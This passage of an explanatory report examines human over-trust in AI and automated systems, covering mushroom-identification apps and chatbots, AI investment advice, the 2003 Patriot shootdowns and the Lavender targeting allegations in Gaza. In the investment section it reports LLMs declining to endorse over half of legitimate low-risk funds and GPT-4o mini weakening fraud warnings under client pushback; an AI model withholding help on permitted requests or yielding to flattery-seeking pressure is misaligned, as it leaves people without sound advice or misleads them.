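In a more serious case in 2026, a family of three from Wuhan, China, picked mushrooms in the hills and checked them with AI before eating them. All three fell ill, and the nine-year-old son developed acute liver failure. He went home after eight days in hospital.

*Boy almost dies after family eats poisonous mushrooms* (Global Times, relaying China News Service) reports that the family received a "non-toxic" result. *一家三口AI识菇中毒* ("Family of three poisoned after AI mushroom identification"; People's Daily Health, 2026) describes what appears to be the same case, but says only that the AI gave no warning that the mushrooms were toxic. Labelling a deadly mushroom safe is a clear mistake. If the app instead named a species without mentioning poison, it may have made the same mistake, or it may not have addressed toxicity at all, in which case the family inferred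 that the mushrooms were safe from the lack of a warning.

People's Daily Health also reports that a parent claimed many years of picking experience and used the AI only as a precautionary check. The parent's confidence in their own judgement may have mattered as much as trust in the AI. Some details may be unreliable, because the headline mentions a four-year-old girl while the text mentions a nine-year-old boy.

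The boy's first symptoms eased and he went to bed without seeing a doctor, but his illness got worse. The toxin in death caps and similar mushrooms often causes a false recovery of a day or two while it attacks the liver. *Amatoxin Intoxication and Wild Mushroom Poisoning*, a medical review, warns that identification apps may also delay treatment by reassuring people who have already eaten something poisonous. That could have happened here, but both accounts suggest that the family waited because his symptoms had eased.

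Eva Kieslichová, who heads the intensive care clinic at the IKEM hospital in Prague, said that a patient there had eaten a death cap because an app recommended it as edible. ČT24's *Aplikace označila jedovatou muchomůrku za jedlou* ("App labelled a poisonous mushroom edible") gives no further details of the case.

| Incident | System was wrong | Person acted on its output | Check within reach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
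| Oregon family, 2015 | Reportedly | Reportedly | Unknown |
| Ohio man, 2022 | Reportedly | Yes, by his own account | Probably, as he was at home |
| Couple with Google Lens | Yes, according to Gilbert | Yes, according to Gilbert | Yes |
| Man in Nara | Yes | Yes, but he already thought they were edible | Yes |
| Wuhan family, 2026 | Accounts differ | Yes, but a parent already felt able to judge | Unknown |
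| Prague patient | Yes, according to a doctor | Yes, according to a doctor | Unknown |

Foragers can always leave a mushroom alone. That makes the app's answer unimportant, but it doesn't check whether the answer was wrong. Having that option is still a strong reason to call eating a mushroom on an app's advice a bad decision, since a meal matters so little compared with a liver.

### How often the tools are wrong

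Whether the victims had reason to trust their apps depends partly on how accurate the apps were. In *A comparison of the accuracy of mushroom identification applications using digital photographs* (2023), Australian researchers tested three apps on photographs of 78 specimens from 2020 and 2021. They had seen more poisonings in which people using such apps had mistaken a poisonous species for an edible one. Three researchers tested each app independently, and a mycologist confirmed each specimen's identity.

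| App | All specimens right | Poisonous specimens right | Death caps right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Picture Mushroom | 49% | 44% | 60% |
| Mushroom Identificator | 35% | 30% | 67% |
| iNaturalist | 35% | 40% | 27% |

These figures are less certain than they look. The published 95% confidence interval for Picture Mushroom's 49% runs from 0% to 100%, much wider than the interval of about 38% to 60% that 78 independent photographs would normally give. Perhaps the researchers averaged over groups of photographs or testers that gave very different results.

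The table also doesn't show how often an app labelled a poisonous mushroom edible. If an app mistakes one deadly *Amanita* for another, a user who trusts the answer still won't eat the mushroom. But Public Citizen says that some of the errors identified toxic species as edible ones, and that the apps sometimes mistook poisonous Australian mushrooms for similar-looking edible species from North America.

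Later tools do better, but their accuracy varies widely. A 2026 study in *npj Science of Food* tested 12 of them on more than 100 photographs of nearly 60 species. According to Sentinel-Times' *Mushroom foragers warned against using AI apps for identification*, the best tool failed almost one time in seven and the worst more than nine times in ten. One tool identified a mushroom as an apple. Accuracy dropped in poor light, when undergrowth hid part of the mushroom, and when the mushroom was young or already cleaned for cooking. The tools rank possible species by probability but show the user only one name, so users can't see whether another species was almost as likely.

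#### General-purpose models

Many people now ask a chatbot instead of a specialised app. Quesma, a software company, tested image-reading models on 1,040 photographs of 55 species found in Poland, mostly 20 per species. Experts had verified the labels. The models had to list the five most likely species by Latin name and nothing else. The table gives the results for some of the deadly species, apparently combining all the models' first guesses. It leaves out guesses that named an inedible species and a few other guesses.

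| Deadly species | Named correctly | Mistaken for an edible species | Mistaken for another poisonous species |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Death cap | 46% | 17% | 15% |
| Funeral bell | 39% | 23% | 10% |
| Fool's funnel | 30% | 49% | 10% |
| Splendid webcap | 16% | 27% | 26% |
| Fatal dapperling | 5% | 32% | 35% |

The models identified the fool's funnel correctly six times as often as the fatal dapperling, but they were also more likely to mistake the fool's funnel for something edible. So a tool's overall accuracy is a poor guide to its safety. Users would have to know how it performs on the species they have picked, and they can't look that up without already knowing the species.

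Centrum.cz's *Chatbot říká, že je houba jedlá* ("The chatbot says the mushroom is edible") reports that, overall, the best models in Quesma's test mistook 11% to 12% of the poisonous mushrooms for edible species, and Grok 4.6 mistook 28%. Even the lowest rate, about one in nine, is more than a thousand times the limit of one in 13,000 in the earlier death cap example.

This test was artificial because the models had no chance to express doubt. Quesma therefore sent photographs with an ordinary question, "What mushroom is that?", and let the models answer freely. It published only hand-picked examples, which can't be used to estimate a rate. For one poisonous mushroom, all eight answers named an edible species, most often shiitake, but seven also included a warning not to eat it.

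It is hard to say whether such an answer is wrong, because it gives the wrong name but the right warning. A user who follows the whole answer stays healthy, while one who believes the name and ignores the warning has trusted only the part they wanted to hear. Reports of poisonings rarely include the answer's wording, so nobody can tell how many victims had read such a warning. Warnings may also become less effective if they appear under every answer, because they don't help users work out which names are wrong. The general lesson about AI in the first Linz experiment had the same weakness.

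Asking a second chatbot is an easy check that sometimes works. Centrum.cz describes a test by a Polish technology site in which four chatbots agreed about only one of six photographs. A user who saw two of them disagree would know that at least one was wrong. But agreement between chatbots is weak evidence that they are right, since five of Quesma's eight answers agreed on shiitake.

### What the poisoning totals show

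The growing number of mushroom poisonings is weaker evidence than the individual cases. In Yang (2026), *Why AI might be behind a surge in cases of mushroom poisoning*, French poison specialists warn of a jump in cases, but they only suspect that it came from people using AI to identify species. Service-Public, the French government's information site, reports that poison centres found cases in which an app's wrong identification had contributed to the confusion between species, though it doesn't give the number of cases.

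The Czech national poison line handled 546 mushroom consultations in September and October of one year, up 67% from 326 in the same months of the previous year. ČT24 reported the rise alongside doctors' warnings about AI, but a good season brings out more pickers and therefore more calls, whether or not they use an app. Of the 546 consultations, 479 involved only mild problems, and the line recorded no serious death cap poisoning that season. Some callers may have been unusually careful. The line's chief doctor said foragers had also begun asking AI how to recognise a poisoning.

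American totals for mushroom poisonings don't show whether AI played a part, and some accounts give them for the wrong period. Public Citizen reports 133,700 poisonings between 1999 and 2019, or about 7,428 a year, with about 700 cases of significant harm and 52 deaths. Quartz's *Don't use AI to identify mushrooms or you might die* gives nearly the same totals for 1999 to 2016. The shorter period is correct, because the figures come from Brandenburg and Ward's *Mushroom poisoning epidemiology in the United States* (2018), which covers those years. It also fits the annual average, since 133,700 divided by 7,428 is 18.

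Brandenburg and Ward counted exposures reported to poison centres, most of which caused little or no harm. Most also involved children under six, who would not have consulted an app. In Australia, nearly half of the more than 400 mushroom exposures reported to the Victorian poisons centre in 2025 involved children under five, according to Sentinel-Times. To find out what AI contributes to these exposures, poison centres would need to ask every adult caller how they identified the mushroom and what answer any app or chatbot gave.

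### Investors who use AI

Clear cases of over-trust in AI investment advice are much harder to find, although many people use such advice. *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (Powdthavee, 2026) cites figures showing that 19% of retail investors (private individuals investing their own money) in 13 countries use AI tools to choose or change their investments, and that 30% do in the United States. These figures show use, which is only the start of the second condition, because they include people who ask a chatbot about a fund and then ignore the answer.

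Financial losses are also harder to interpret than poisonings. A laboratory can test whether a mushroom was poisonous, but after an investment fails, someone would have to show that the advice was bad given what anyone could have known at the time.

Two of the best-known losses involving AI fail the test for other reasons. In 2018 the Hong Kong investor Li Kin-kan lost more than $20 million in a single day through K1, a program that traded on predictions about the stock market. He claimed in court that the firm selling K1 had exaggerated what it could do, so if he trusted anything too much, it was probably the firm's claims. K1 placed trades automatically, so nobody read its advice and decided to follow it.

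The other case is Mirror Trading International, which took about $1.7 billion in bitcoin from at least 23,000 people by promising them profits from an automated trading program. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives markets, used it as an example in a 2024 advisory warning that AI can't turn trading bots into "money machines". Exaggerated ideas about AI may have led the victims to believe a person who claimed to own a profitable program, but they weren't following an AI's recommendations.

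Regulators have also warned about genuine AI advice. In 2025 the European Securities and Markets Authority cautioned investors that publicly available AI tools may give inaccurate or outdated information and that they shouldn't rely on these tools alone. Such warnings show that regulators take the risk seriously, but they don't establish that people have lost money by trusting AI too much.

#### When the AI gives the better warning

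People can also lose money by rejecting good advice. Powdthavee compared seven LLMs with 1,201 people who acted as financial advisers. The 12 investments ranged from index funds to outright frauds, such as schemes promising impossible returns. The client asked for an honest assessment in half of the LLM conversations and was already keen on the investment in the other half. The client then pressed the adviser further, for example by expressing commitment or claiming to have done research.

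Powdthavee expected the LLMs to tell keen clients what they wanted to hear, since developers train them partly on human approval. They didn't. On a scale from 0 (no warning) to 5 (an unambiguous fraud warning), they averaged 4.64 for frauds when the client was keen and 4.57 when the client was neutral. The table shows how often each kind of adviser endorsed an investment in its first reply:

| Investment | People | LLMs |
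| --- | --- | --- |
| Low risk and legitimate | 78.3% | 44.1% |
| Medium risk | 41.1% | 0.5% |
| Fraudulent | 13% to 14% | 0% |

Someone who ignored an LLM's warning and asked a friend instead would therefore have about one chance in seven of hearing that a fraud was a good idea. But the LLMs also endorsed fewer than half of the legitimate low-risk funds (first row), so some of their success with frauds may come from a general tendency not to endorse investments.

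A rough calculation shows what this reluctance could cost. Suppose an investor considers 100 offers, of which 90 are sound and ten are frauds, and puts $1,000 into each one the adviser endorses. With a human adviser, the investor buys about 70 sound investments and 1.4 frauds. With an LLM, they buy about 40 sound investments and no frauds. If a fraud takes the whole $1,000 and a sound investment earns $50 a year, an investor who uses the LLM instead of the human avoids about $1,400 in fraud losses but misses about $1,500 in earnings in the first year. Real investors would probably lose less from the LLM's caution, because its replies about sound funds contained almost no warnings, and many people would buy a fund that an adviser described favourably but did not endorse.

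The LLMs also differed from one another. GPT-4o mini, a small and now outdated model, gave strong warnings at first, but they weakened by an average of 2.33 points when the client pushed back, while Claude's and Gemini's grew slightly stronger. Gemini's warnings about medium-risk investments were much weaker than the others', averaging 1.93 compared with Claude's 3.60. Someone who has learned to trust one model's warnings can't assume that another's are as good.

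The human advisers were members of the public, not professionals. Most scored high on a financial literacy scale, but a licensed adviser might do better, and more than a quarter of those who had to respond to the client's pressure wrote nothing usable. The study also didn't ask anyone to decide whether to believe an LLM, so it shows that rejecting AI advice can be a mistake, but not how often people make that mistake.

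### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The best-documented military case is older than modern AI. During the invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air defence system tracked aircraft and missiles by radar and classified them with software that followed fixed rules. On 23 March 2003 a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. On 2 April another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

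In 2004 the UK Ministry of Defence published the findings of its board of inquiry into the loss of the Tornado. The Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and showed it heading straight for the battery. The crew interrogated it electronically and got no response, probably because of a fault in the Tornado's identification equipment. They had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence.

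The system was wrong and the crew acted on its output, but it is harder to say whether they could have checked it. The battery's own communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew lacked a full picture of the aircraft around them. The board thought a wider picture would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft. It also found that if they had delayed firing, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Waiting would therefore probably have revealed the error, but it could have killed the crew if the target had really been a missile.

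The danger of waiting depends on how many alarms were false. The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, reported in 2005 that there had been about 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. If the software had recognised every missile but also mistaken one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile, there would have been four false alarms for every real one. A crew that fired at every alarm would then have been attacking its own side 80% of the time. The software could still have seemed very reliable to its users, because it would have classified 99.9% of friendly flights correctly.

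The Defense Science Board also found that the system operated largely automatically and that the army had trained its operators to trust the software. This is close to an official finding of over-trust, but it concerns the army's procedures more than the judgement of the crew, who did as they were trained. The board considered the approach suitable for heavy missile attacks, but the Patriots in Iraq faced few missiles and many friendly aircraft.

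The second shootdown fits the test less well. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), a book on autonomous weapons, the Patriot's screens showed a ballistic missile that didn't exist. The commander ordered the launchers to be ready but hadn't decided to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it launched by itself. People had believed a false track, but nobody acted on a recommendation to shoot. They didn't understand what the machine would do next, and reading the screen more sceptically might not have prevented the shootdown.

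### AI-supported targeting in Gaza

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation of a system called Lavender in the Israeli magazines +972 and Local Call. His sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza. They claimed that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army had approved its use after a check of a sample found it right about 90% of the time. Some said they spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was male.

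The Israeli army denied much of this. It said that it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently to confirm that it met the requirements of international law and the army's own rules.

If the officers' account is right, the system was sometimes wrong and people acted on its output with very little checking. An error rate of 10% across the whole list would mean about 3,700 people were wrongly marked. But the 90% accuracy figure came from a sample, and not everyone on a list becomes the target of a strike. Establishing over-trust in a particular strike would require knowing what the system had shown, whether the target was a civilian, and what a longer examination of the intelligence would have revealed. The reporting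 describes a general practice and doesn't answer these questions for individual strikes.

Even if they are all true, the allegations also don't clearly show over-trust. By the officers' account, the army knew roughly how often Lavender was wrong and used it anyway. A commander who believes that a system is right 90% of the time, when it is, has calibrated trust. The decision to strike would then reflect how many wrongful deaths the commander was willing to accept. That may be a much graver charge than over-trust, but it is a different one, and better information about the system's accuracy wouldn't change the decision. An officer who was never told about the 10% error rate, or who assumed that somebody else had already checked the target, would be a better example of over-trust.

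Israeli personnel in the targeting experiment were averse to the algorithm, but this doesn't refute Abraham's sources. Study participants have time to think and no quota of targets to meet, and their superiors haven't told them to treat the system's output as an order.

In 2025 the Associated Press reported an error that an Israeli intelligence officer caught before anyone acted on it. According to the officer, a system had linked people to militants because of a spreadsheet with the Arabic title "finals". The officer looked at the spreadsheet and saw that it was a list of about 1,000 students taking exams. This was not a case of over-trust, but it shows that checking the source document can expose this kind of error if the person making the decision has access to it and time to open it.
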